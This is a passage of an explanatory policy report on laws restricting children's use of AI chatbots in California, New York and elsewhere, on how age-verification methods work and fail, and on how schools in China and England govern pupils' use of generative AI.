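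Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from behaving in fourteen listed ways with a child. Some are obviously dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm. Others are emotionally manipulative, such as expressing or simulating romantic interest, claiming to have feelings, suggesting that the child needs to come back often, praising the child excessively, or asking for gifts as a condition of continuing the relationship. Parents cannot waive these rules, so in practice California will ban romantic characters for minors, as China does.

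The crisis rules differ more from China's. When a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It may not notify the parent if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm, an exception the Chinese Measures lack. If it does notify the parent, it must tell the child. If a child dies or seriously harms themselves because of conversations with the chatbot, the company must keep the relevant records for at least three years, since families will need them if they sue.

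### Audits, penalties and a six-month gap

Under Adam's Law, independent auditors will check whether companies comply. Companies have until 1 January 2029 to complete a first audit of chatbots that are already available, and must repeat it every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. This exemption probably applies to most makers of dedicated companion apps, but not to the companies behind the large general assistants. The attorney general receives a summary and can demand the full report for cause, while the public sees only a high-level summary.

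Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, so a single fault affecting thousands of children could cost a company tens of millions of dollars. Families can also sue for damages if a child suffers actual harm from a breach of the rules on crisis response, default settings or chatbot behaviour. For emotional harm, they must show serious emotional distress, and a child who has only become attached to a character would struggle to meet that standard.

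SB 1119's timetable appears to contain a mistake. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes SB 243's three duties to known minors on that date, but the duties that replace them start six months later. As the text stands, between January and July neither law will require companies to remind minors to take breaks or to keep sexually explicit content away from them. The general duties on suicide and disclosure remain, and companies might keep their existing safeguards anyway, but minors will have less legal protection during those months than they have now.

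### New York's twelve banned features

Hochul signed S9051B, which has a much broader definition than California's law, on 28 October 2026. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". Read plainly, that includes ChatGPT. The law exempts tools for customer service, efficiency, research or technical assistance only if they cannot respond on other topics, and a general assistant can. Systems for a business's internal use are also exempt. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that no ruling or regulation has yet applied the definition to a general-purpose product.

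The law bans twelve kinds of feature. Three of the bans cover the worst content: promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouraging a child to keep secrets or avoid help; and sexually explicit material. Most of the rest concern the way a chatbot presents itself. It may not:

- suggest that it is a human character, is alive or has emotions;
- claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, or the role of an authority figure;
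- express opinions as its own or make emotional appeals;
- flatter the user;
- raise the user's feelings unprompted;
- use what it learned about the user's health or personal life more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session.

The remaining bans cover deceiving minors about whether the chatbot is a machine, putting engagement ahead of safety, and any other feature simulating companionship that the attorney general adds by regulation.

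Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media called New York's law the strongest of its kind in the country, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). It reaches further into ordinary conversation than California's law does. A 15-year-old who asks an assistant to play Abraham Lincoln for a history project is asking for a human character. A chatbot that introduces itself as her maths tutor could be claiming a professional relationship, and one that says which of two essay openings it prefers could be expressing a personal opinion. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the privacy research group Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

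New York's rule on memory has a more serious problem, because it has no exception for information a chatbot needs to keep a child safe. California's law and the European Commission's proposal both let a chatbot remember such information. If a child mentions suicide on Monday, the New York law appears to prevent the chatbot from using that information on Tuesday. The attorney general, who can write rules to implement the law, would be wise to deal with this first.

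California also tolerates more failure than New York, because it lets a company defend itself by showing that it took reasonable measures. New York bans features that generate the forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction, and large language models are too unpredictable for any company to guarantee that a chatbot will never flatter a teenager. Enforcement will therefore depend heavily on which breaches the attorney general judges worth pursuing.

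Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and can seek up to $25,000 per violation. The text does not specify whether a violation is a feature, a conversation or a single sentence. The attorney general can also ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, which a large company may fear more than a fine. Families cannot sue under this law. An earlier version of the bill would have let injured users claim punitive damages, according to Bot Mutiny.

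The bill's text gives a start date of 1 January 2027, though Bot Mutiny found a news report that gave 1 June. The date and the details could still change, because New York governors can agree "chapter amendments" with the legislature after a bill has passed (MultiState, *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*, 2026).

### How companies will have to learn users' ages

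California will rely mainly on devices to establish users' ages. Under a separate law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, operating systems must collect a user's age when someone sets up an account and send apps a signal that places the user in one of four groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. A chatbot company that receives the signal counts as knowing the user's age group. The signal is accurate only if the age entered on the device is correct.

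A website opened in a browser may receive no signal, in which case the company must follow the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The attorney general's proposed regulations under that law allow face scans, government identification and cryptographic proofs that reveal only whether the user is a minor. They do not allow self-declaration. If the final regulations also exclude it, the company could have to meet a stricter standard for checking age on its website than in its app.

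California lets a company avoid age checks by treating every user as a child, but few companies will want to. The default settings on memory, notifications and time would then apply to everyone until the company actually knew that a user was an adult. A programmer who relied on an assistant at work, for example, would be locked out after two hours. California therefore comes close to requiring age checks for general assistants.

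New York accepts a typed birth date only from users who say they are minors. Until the state has detailed regulations, companies must offer at least two age-check methods that reasonably guard against evasion. At least one must work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. Companies must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it.

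| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Chatbots covered | When the rules for minors apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 companion law | In force since November 2025 | AI companions | No separate rules for minors |
| California SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Those able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | When the company knows the user is a minor |
| California SB 1119 | Passed; takes effect 1 January 2027, most duties 1 July 2027 | Same as SB 243 | After an age check, or to all users |
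| New York S9051B | Passed; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Nearly all conversational generative AI | To everyone not shown to be an adult |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 | Passed; regulations in draft in August 2026 | Any public conversational AI service | After age estimation |

### What the First Amendment allows

Because the chatbot laws are so new, the important court cases are about pornography and social media. Those cases suggest that a state can defend an age check more easily than a rule about what a chatbot may say.

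In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify users' ages (*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*). The majority reasoned that a state may keep such material from minors, and that checking ages is an ordinary way to do so, even though it also burdens adults. This reasoning fits a companion app that sells sexual role play, but it fits a homework assistant poorly because minors have a right to most of what the assistant produces.

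Lower courts are now deciding how far the *Paxton* ruling extends. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which includes Ohio, upheld that state's restrictions on minors' use of social media. Masnick (2026), in *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment In Sixth Circuit’s Ohio Social Media Ruling*, a post on the technology blog Techdirt, accuses the judges of falling for a moral panic. He also criticizes most internet companies for staying out of *Paxton*, which he says they did to avoid being seen defending pornography. The Ohio ruling does not bind courts in California or New York, but both states can cite it to defend their own laws.

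New York's chatbot law, S9051B, borrows its age-check methods from the state's SAFE for Kids Act, a social media law. Dickerson (2026) reports in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* that the trade group NetChoice sued in November to block that act. A victory for NetChoice would not necessarily leave the chatbot law without age checks, because the chatbot law sets its own requirements for when the borrowed regulations are not in effect. But a court that found age checks for social media unconstitutional might well reach the same conclusion about age checks for ChatGPT.

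Laws that require companies to display a message face a different objection, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech. NetChoice has challenged New York's mental health warnings for social media on that ground, and a court has already blocked a similar measure in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. A required notice that a chatbot is a machine should be safer from such a challenge because it states a plain fact, whereas scientists still argue about how social media affects mental health.

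The bans on chatbot behaviour are the most vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, holding that games are protected speech and that a state has no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. If a chatbot's replies are speech too, New York's bans on flattery and personal opinions restrict speech based on its content, which courts rarely allow.

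Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's replies are speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of the lawsuit brought by Sewell Setzer's mother, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that Character.AI's output was protected. Defenders of the new laws can argue that nobody is expressing anything when a model generates a declaration of love, and that the state is regulating a defective product. Companies can answer that people design the character and that users have a right to receive its output. If the companies win, California is better placed because its rules on time limits, memory settings and risk assessments do not depend on what the chatbot says. Its list of forbidden behaviour would face the same challenge as New York's.

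### The push for a single federal rule

Companies that dislike the state laws also hope that Congress will replace them. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. She warns of a patchwork that complicates compliance without protecting children, and would rather see parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms than age verification and blanket bans. State laws do differ, and a product designed for California could break New York law by remembering that a 17-year-old had been feeling anxious.

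Federal law can override state law, which is known as pre-emption. President Donald Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and this one called for federal legislation that would leave state child safety rules in place. A draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September 2026 would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By early December, however, the three main proposals in Congress for regulating the most advanced AI would have left stronger state laws in place, according to the newsletter Transformer.

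The GUARD Act, sponsored by Senator Josh Hawley, is the bill most like China's ban. It would ban AI companions for minors and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Hawley's office, but it has not become law.

The House of Representatives has moved furthest on a package of online safety bills called the KIDS Act, unrelated to the EU proposal of the same name. It passed the package by 267 votes to 117 in June, without the duty of care that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The version that a House committee approved in March included the SAFE BOTs Act, which would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, advise children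 to take a break after three hours and stop posing as doctors or therapists (Axios, *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*). California adopted roughly the same duties in 2025 and is about to replace them. If Congress made them the national maximum, it would cancel most of what the two states have just passed. House leaders revised the package in June partly to meet Democrats' concerns about state laws (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill*).

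The Senate Commerce Committee approved four children's bills on 5 August, including the Kids Online Safety Act, which contains the duty of care, and the CHATBOT Act. According to Liu's *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (2026), the measures would give parents more control over minors' use of social media, chatbots and AI toys. The Youth AI Privacy Act would limit manipulative design, ban advertising to minors through chatbots and restrict the use of their data for training. The committee removed the Act's private right of action, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that supports the bill.

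COPPA 2.0, an update to COPPA, would extend privacy protection to teenagers. The Senate has passed it by unanimous consent, as The Washington Times (2026) reported in May, but it is not law either. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these bills that has not passed both chambers by then has to start again.

For now, the federal government can regulate children's use of chatbots only under older laws. The Federal Trade Commission enforces COPPA and has opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. State attorneys general have also sued AI companies under general consumer protection laws, which do not depend on the new statutes.

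### The two children in California and New York

Both children may use a general assistant for homework in either state, although the company's terms may exclude the 12-year-old. If the company knows the child is under 13, COPPA also requires it to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information. In California, from July 2027, an assistant that counts as a companion chatbot will have to stop after an hour unless a parent changes the setting. Parents will also be able to block either child completely, because the law gives them that power until the child is 16. New York's law gives parents no role. From January, the assistant may help either child with an essay for as long as they like, but it may not flatter them, offer its own opinions or use what they told it about their personal lives the day before.

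The romantic character is legal for both children in both states today. California's SB 243 requires reasonable measures against sexually explicit content, but only if the company knows the child is a minor. New York's current law requires only notices and a crisis protocol.

In 2027 it becomes illegal to offer the character to either child, from January in New York and from July in California. The company will not be excused if the 15-year-old entered a false birth date at sign-up. But in California he may still reach the character through an app on a phone that someone registered as an adult's.

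## How do age checks work, and how often do they fail?

An age check can mistake a minor for an adult or an adult for a minor. Testers can measure both errors, but many failures have little to do with accuracy, because the company never runs the check or lets the user repeat it until the result changes. Companies did both under Australia's under-16 social media rule. The rule doesn't cover ordinary chatbots, but their makers use many of the same methods, so the Australian results are a good guide to how well age checks will work under chatbot laws.

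### Typing in a birth date

With self-declaration, a child only has to lie once, because the company keeps the false birth date. A 12-year-old who claims to be 14 will be 16 in the company's records two years later.

Asking users their age still helps somewhat, because many children tell the truth. Since August 2026, anyone who tells ChatGPT they are 13 to 17 has automatically received a restricted version, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Companies can also make lying harder by refusing a second birth date from anyone whose first one made them too young. Some Australian platforms refused second attempts for only a few hours, so a child could return the next day and claim to be older, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a report on the rule's first three months.

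### Checking a document or an official record

A document check compares a person with an identity document. OpenAI uses the contractor Persona for this, mainly so that adults can correct ChatGPT when it mistakes them for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the user takes a live selfie, photographs a government ID, or does both, depending on the country. The ID must show a name, a photo and a date of birth, but the user may cover the ID number. Persona checks the date of birth and compares the photo with the selfie. It deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age.

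Young people usually get around this check, and checks through a bank, credit card or mobile phone operator, by having an adult pass it for them. An older brother can pass the check and hand over the account, because a single check shows only who was holding the phone at the time. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that German rules on material such as hardcore pornography address this by requiring a secure login at every visit as well as reliable identification. Logging in each time is a reasonable requirement for a pornography site, but it would be a heavy burden for a pupil who opens a homework assistant ten times a day.

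In the basic form of China's real-name registration for video games, the player enters a name and a national identity number, which contains the date of birth. The game company sends them to a state system, which confirms that they match. The company and the state learn who holds the account, but not who is playing. A child who knows a grandparent's name and number can therefore pass as an adult unless the company also compares the player's face with an official photo.

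### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation does not require the user's name. The user looks into a camera, and software trained on photos of people of known ages estimates their age. The software can run on the phone or on a server, and the company can delete the photo immediately afterwards. Unlike face recognition, it does not identify the person by comparing their face with a stored picture.

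The most detailed independent test comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) tested companies' algorithms on about 11 million photos from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. The August 2025 edition covers 33 algorithms. On the immigration office photos of people aged 18 to 24, the average error in estimated age ranged from 2.2 years for the best algorithm to 5.9 for the worst.

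With errors that large, a company can't rely on an estimate of 18, so it can set a higher "challenge age", as a shop does when it asks anyone who looks under 25 for ID. Anyone the software judges to be below the challenge age must prove their age in another way.

Even with a challenge age of 25, the results varied widely by product and by the child's age. The best algorithm for 17-year-olds, from the French company Idemia, wrongly passed 0.1% of 14-year-olds and 1.9% of 17-year-olds. The newest algorithm from Yoti, a British company that sells age checks, wrongly passed 1.0% and 6.7%. The worst algorithm passed 24.6% of 14-year-olds and more than half of 17-year-olds. A law that requires facial age estimation without setting an accuracy standard would allow products as inaccurate as the worst one.

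The errors also differ by sex and region of birth. Yoti's algorithm passed 12% of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia but 2% of the boys, and 11% of the girls born in East Africa but about 1% of the boys. Most of the other algorithms also passed more girls than boys. Newer algorithms have reduced the differences between groups, and the lowest error at a challenge age of 25 was 1.7% in May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

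Estimates for the same person also vary from one picture to the next, so a child who fails a check may pass it a minute later. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on nearly 2,000 daily self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina. Even the steadiest estimates varied by about two years, although the camera and the pose hardly changed. In a one-minute video of one of the researchers, the estimates shifted as he talked, smiled and frowned, and they tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses.

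The technology probably works less well in practice than it did in the NIST tests. Those tests did not include disguises, make-up or other tricks, or live sessions in which a child could try again or put an older friend in front of the camera. The algorithms also passed more minors when the photos were of lower quality, so more minors may pass with selfies taken in poor light.

### Inferring age from what users do

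In January 2026, OpenAI announced a system that estimates ChatGPT users' ages (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). It considers the general topics of a user's conversations, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how old the account is. If it estimates that the user is under 18, ChatGPT switches the account to the teenage version. OpenAI does not need to collect new documents from users, but it has to analyse the behaviour of adults as well as children.

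OpenAI's system mistook about 12% of minors for adults, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so an error rate of that size would affect about 12 million of them. The figure dates from when OpenAI was planning an adult mode with erotic content, which it later postponed, and the system may have improved since.

A test in late summer 2026 gave a worse result. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers opened accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT that they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged this, but the accounts never switched to the teenage version, even after many days. The test accounts probably had less history than a real teenager's, so the result may not apply to a child who has used ChatGPT for a year. But a child who opens a new account with a false birth date is in the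 same position as the testers, and age inference is supposed to catch such children.

The system also mistakes adults for teenagers. Some users complained that ChatGPT had put them in the teenage version and that they would have to give up privacy to leave it, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*.

Both errors occur because minors and adults can give similar clues about their age. A mention of an exam may come from a pupil, a teacher, a parent or an adult remembering school, and a lonely student of 19 sounds much like a lonely pupil of 17. In *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the problem using 8,328 artificial Chinese conversations they had created. Their software linked each clue to the person speaking and quoted the words it relied on. It scored about six percentage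 points higher than simply asking the same language model, on a combined measure of how many minors it found and how often it was right. The researchers also gave difficult conversations to 50 people, who disagreed about some of them.

Such a system also needs a rule for conversations that contain too few clues. Zhang and colleagues' software classifies those speakers as not minors, but they note that this doesn't show the speakers are adults, and that a company could choose a more cautious default. A child who asks only for help with French verbs would pass as an adult under the software's rule, while the more cautious default would put many adults in the teenage version.

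A voice gives the software more information, but not enough to estimate age reliably. In the tests for *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026), Google's Gemini wrongly classified children as over 13 in 3.6% of 84 attempts with audio, and as over 18 in 9.5%. With text, error rates in a single experiment ranged from 1.6% to 51.7% depending on the language model, so companies that use a general language model to guess age can't assume that one will do as well as another.

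### Asking a parent

A parental consent check has to establish that the person consenting is an adult and is responsible for the child. The text-message check suggested in the Chinese standard establishes neither. A payment card is better evidence that the person is an adult, but children borrow cards too.

Better proof means collecting documents about both the parent and the child, and perhaps evidence of how they are related. It also creates a circular problem, which Lueks and colleagues describe in their account of EU data protection law. A company needs to know a child's age to decide whether it needs a parent's consent, but finding out the age already involves processing the child's data.

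In Australia, some platforms required proof of parenthood, such as a lawyer's letter, from parents who reported that their child was too young for an account. eSafety found that these platforms did not always require equally strong proof from people who claimed to be a parent and vouched that a child was 16. This made it easier for someone claiming to be a parent to get a child approved than for an actual parent to get an underage child's account removed.

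### Proving "over 18" without giving a name

A digital credential lets someone prove their age to a service that hasn't checked it itself. A government office or a bank checks the person's age once and puts a signed statement, such as "over 18", on their phone. When a chatbot company asks for proof, the phone sends the statement, and the company uses the signature to confirm that it came from a trusted issuer. The company learns only that the user is an adult.

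In a well-designed system, the issuer does not find out which services the person uses. Each proof also looks different, so two companies can't compare records and recognise the same customer. The EU's age verification app follows this approach.

Anonymous proofs of age make cheating harder to detect, because a company can't easily see that one 19-year-old has supplied proofs to 200 schoolchildren. Designers can limit how many proofs a phone sends in a day, or require a fingerprint each time. These measures would stop most large-scale sharing, but not a parent who unlocks the phone for a child.

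A simpler version is the device signal that California will require. Apple already lets apps request the age range linked to a device, but this works only if companies request it. eSafety found that some platforms had not, even though some of them had argued for years that app stores should do more to check age.

### How many of the blocked users are minors?

Whether an error rate is tolerable depends partly on who uses the service. Suppose a check lets 10% of minors through and wrongly blocks 5% of adults. The table applies these rates to two services with 10,000 users each.

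| Illustrative result | Service with 2,000 minors | Service with 100 minors |
|---|---|---|
| Minors blocked | 1,800 | 90 |
| Minors let through | 200 | 10 |
| Adults wrongly blocked | 400 | 495 |
| Minors as a share of everyone blocked | 82% | 15% |

The check is the same in both columns, but most of the people it blocks on the second service are adults, because that service has so many adults who can be mistaken for minors. A homework assistant is more like the first service, and a tool for accountants is more like the second. Test results can mislead for the same reason. Half of the speakers in Zhang and colleagues' test conversations were minors, so if software that looked precise there were used on a service with few children, adults would make up a much larger share of the people it flagged.

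ChatGPT lies between the two. OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users in September 2026. If about 100 million of them are minors, a 12% error rate would leave 88 million minors correctly identified. If the system also mistook 5% of the other 900 million users for minors, a figure assumed here for illustration, it would put 45 million adults in the teenage version, where they would make up about a third of users.

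### Moving the threshold

A company can reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other, as the NIST results show for facial age estimation. The next table applies the error rates of Yoti's newest algorithm in the 2025 edition to the illustrative service with 2,000 minors and 8,000 adults.

| Challenge age | Minors wrongly passed | Adults sent to a second check | Minors passed, out of 2,000 | Adults sent on, out of 8,000 |
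|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 4.8% | 5.3% | 96 | 424 |
| 25 | 1.6% | 9.2% | 32 | 736 |
| 28 | 0.4% | 15.2% | 8 | 1,216 |
| 31 | 0.1% | 21.6% | 2 | 1,728 |

Raising the challenge age from 22 to 25 keeps out 64 more minors and inconveniences 312 more adults. Raising it from 28 to 31 keeps out only six more minors and inconveniences 512 more adults. The percentages assume equal numbers of adults at every age from 18 to 71. Chatbot users are probably younger on average, so a real company would send more of them to a second check.

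The method suits an age limit of 18 because most adults can use a document or a bank account for the second check. It works much worse at 16. A buffer of several years would send nearly every 16- and 17-year-old to a second check, and they are the least likely to have a driving licence or a credit card. Without a buffer, a small error would let a 15-year-old pass. This problem affects any law that sets different rules for younger and older teenagers.

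### What happened under Australia's under-16 rule

Platforms in Australia told eSafety that they had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and more than 300,000 others by March 2026. Meta alone blocked more than 750,000, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. But these figures count accounts, and one child may have several, including some the child had stopped using.

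An eSafety survey of 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15, conducted in January and February 2026, gives a better idea of how many children the rule affected. Of these parents, 49.7% said their child had at least one account on a platform before the rule, and 31.3% said their child had one afterwards. That is a large fall in two months, but more than six in ten of the children with accounts apparently still had one. About 69% of the children who had been on Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok were still there, as were 64% of those on Facebook and 49% of those on YouTube. The real shares may be higher, since some parents will not know about every account.

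Two-thirds of the parents whose children had kept an account said this was because the platform had not yet asked the child to verify their age. Better facial age estimation would not have helped those platforms, because the children had not been scanned. Most platforms did not check age when someone opened an account. Some used age inference to find underage users later, but the software could take months to flag an account with confidence. Others did not use inference for this purpose at all.

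The checks that children did face were often lenient. At least one platform invited users who had already said they were under 16 to take an age check in case they had made a mistake. This was meant to help 16-year-olds who had entered the wrong date, but it also let 14-year-olds try to pass. The government's Age Assurance Technology Trial had already found that facial age estimation works well for people far above or below an age limit but makes more mistakes close to it, so the platforms would have known that some of these children would pass.

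Some platforms also allowed ten or more attempts, although the usual advice is no more than five. If a 15-year-old had a 10% chance of passing each time and the attempts were independent, the chance of passing at least once would be 41% after five attempts and 65% after ten. The true figures would be lower, because some children consistently look older or younger than they are, so attempts are not fully independent. But a check that a child can repeat without limit is still much weaker than its published error rate suggests.

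eSafety recommends using several methods in sequence, so that a doubtful result leads to a stronger check. Someone who has passed a face scan but still seems to be under 16 should next need a bank record or an ID. Some platforms instead let the child repeat the scan that had worked the first time.

eSafety did not find widespread blocking of people who were 16 or older. This is reassuring, but it is also what one would expect from lenient checks, and stricter ones would probably produce more complaints from older teenagers.

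### Privacy, anonymity and people without documents

The main objection to age checks is that a law meant to protect children makes everybody identify themselves. This is especially worrying with chatbots, because people ask them about illnesses, debts and marriages. The usual response is to split the information between two companies, as OpenAI does with Persona. The company that checks the ID does not need to see the conversations, and the chatbot company does not receive the ID. This helps, but the user still has to trust both companies to follow the arrangement, and the company that checks the ID learns which service sent the user. A credential that hides the service from the issuer solves that problem, unless the service requires an account in the user's real name.

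Identity documents collected for age checks can be exposed in a breach. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that an attack on a contractor may have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review appeals about age. Deleting images after a few days limits how much a thief can take, and not collecting them is safer still. But these precautions are most likely to fail during appeals, because someone has to look at the evidence again. People may send a passport to appeal a face scan's mistake, so an inaccurate check that seems private can lead to the collection of many documents.

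Age inference requires no documents, but it raises a different privacy problem because the company analyses everyone's behaviour to find the minority who are children. OpenAI lets eligible adults avoid this by verifying their age with Persona, so they must choose which kind of data to give up. As a partial remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose software that first decides whether there is a good reason to infer the speaker's age, and a single mention of school is not enough. This would reduce needless profiling, but a system that had to catch children who say little about themselves would need to infer age more often.

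Lueks and colleagues also point to a German law that requires online services to allow anonymous or pseudonymous use where technically feasible and reasonable. A rule that forces people to open an account just to prove their age may conflict with it. A service could check ages and still comply with this law by accepting an anonymous credential without an account, but chatbot companies have other reasons to want accounts, such as selling subscriptions.

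Some adults have no passport, driving licence or bank account, and others don't own a suitable phone. Offering several methods, as New York will require, solves most of this problem, but the method that needs no document will often be a face scan. A 19-year-old without documents who looks 19 would fail a face scan with a challenge age of 25 and have no other way to prove their age. ChatGPT keeps such a person's account open with teenage protections, while an adults-only service would shut them out.

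Matching the strictness of the check to the risk would limit all of these problems. Lueks and colleagues conclude from European data protection guidance that document checks for every online service would usually be disproportionate, while access to adult content can justify stronger methods. Under this approach, a chatbot would ask for proof of age before erotic role play but not before helping with algebra.

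An age credential can hide a reader's name, but no technical design can stop a government from later using the same system to keep teenagers from other material. Once every phone can prove its owner's age, a government could extend the requirement from pornography to news or political discussion by changing the law, without new technology.

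## What do schools allow pupils to do with generative AI?

A school doesn't need an age check, because it already knows every pupil's date of birth. A 12-year-old who is too young for a consumer chatbot may therefore use a similar model through a school account. The school is the company's customer, so staff can switch features off and see how pupils use the tool.

Parents may have less say over AI used at school than over an app at home. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission lets a school give the parental consent that COPPA requires, as long as the company uses the data only for the school's purposes. In the UK, the Information Commissioner says companies offering generative AI to children will probably rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that needs no consent. AI can also arrive inside software that a school already uses. In April 2026 an MP asked whether schools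 and parents had to agree before AI features in products such as Google Workspace for Education reached primary pupils, according to Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* (2026). The minister, Olivia Bailey, replied that schools should carefully assess any use by pupils, and referred to her department's product standards.

### China sets limits by school stage

China's Ministry of Education published two documents together in May 2025, one on AI lessons and one on pupils' use of generative AI, as reported in People's Daily's *China issues guidelines to promote AI education in primary and secondary schools* (2025). The second, the Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025), has a different limit for each stage:

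- Primary pupils may not use open-ended content generation on their own, though teachers may use it as a classroom aid.
- Middle school pupils, in grades 7 to 9, may analyse the logic of AI-generated content "to a moderate extent".
- High school pupils may use it for exploratory learning that draws on how the technology works.

The guide does not define "open-ended", but it presumably allows primary pupils to use a program that marks handwriting and bars them from using a general assistant such as Doubao.

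The guide says pupils of all ages should not simply copy AI text into their homework, use AI in tests or turn to it before consulting a good textbook. They should also avoid overusing it for work that calls for creative or personal expression. Teachers may not have AI answer pupils' questions in the teacher's place, and should not use its output directly to evaluate pupils. Local education departments should keep a "whitelist" of tools that schools may use. The guide sets no penalties, so it is formally advice, but the departments it addresses also supervise the schools.

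The guide's rules on emotional support are surprisingly loose. Pupils may confide in an AI assistant about anxiety over schoolwork and receive "emotional comfort", with teachers and parents supervising. If a school followed this suggestion every week, its study assistant might fall under the 2026 Measures on anthropomorphic interaction services.

China is also making AI a school subject. Beijing requires at least eight class hours a year, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Guangzhou's plan for 2025 to 2027, the 广州市教育局's *关于深化广州市中小学人工智能与教育融合创新的若干措施（2025-2027年）*, requires at least three lessons a term in grades 1 and 2 and one every two weeks in grades 3 to 8. The older children would have 20 lessons over a 40-week school year. The Chinese Ministry of Education's national *“AI + Education” Action Plan* (April 2026) aims for AI education at every stage of schooling by 2030 and calls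 for security reviews of the models that schools use.

The newest document from China's education ministry, dated 17 November 2026, is a framework of 12 indicators of AI literacy covering values, knowledge, skills and thinking. Local authorities must include AI literacy in their evaluations of pupils and of education quality (中国教育新闻网, *教育部印发《中小学生人工智能素养框架（2026年版）》*, 2026). A ministry official warned local authorities not to turn AI literacy into another exam target, a real risk in Chinese schools.

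### England sets standards for the product

England has no national limit on pupils' AI use by year group. Schools decide whether pupils may use AI, and the government advises on what makes a product suitable. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* standards, last updated on 19 January 2026, are mainly for companies that sell to schools.

The most distinctive standards concern "cognitive offloading", or letting the machine do one's thinking. By default, a product should start with hints, ask the pupil to attempt a first step and give the final answer or complete solution only after a genuine attempt. It should also record offloading and report it to teachers, for instance when a pupil pastes in text instead of writing it or accepts an auto-complete suggestion of more than a few words.

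Other standards are meant to prevent pupils from becoming attached to chatbots. A school chatbot should not flatter pupils, draw them into talking about their feelings or use phrases such as "I think". It should have no name or avatar that suggests a person, except in a short role play with a teaching purpose, such as practising French. Time limits should apply by default, and only staff should be able to lift them. Much of this resembles New York's new chatbot law, but the department, unlike New York, can't seek penalties from a company that ignores its rules.

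If a pupil seems distressed, the product should direct the child to human help and, where necessary, alert the school's safeguarding lead, who is responsible for child protection. The warning signs include mentions of suicide and a sudden increase in use at night. Like China's duty to contact a guardian, this brings in an adult who can reach the child, but it may make some pupils less willing to confide. It also requires the software to monitor what pupils write. The standards reduce this intrusion a little, since routine reports to teachers should show how much personal material a pupil shares but not its content.

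Many products may not meet the standards. When the department updated them, Davies suspected in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations* (2026) that many tools in schools would fall short. The EDDS Institute, which audited ten education platforms in 2025 and 2026, told Parliament that current checks rely on documents and don't test whether systems work safely in real conditions.

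The government proposed a stronger system on 10 November 2026. Companies would have to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children" (Tes, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*, 2026). The department would run a certification scheme itself, and ministers may make it a legal requirement if too few companies join (Lucas, *Ed tech certification scheme*, 2026).

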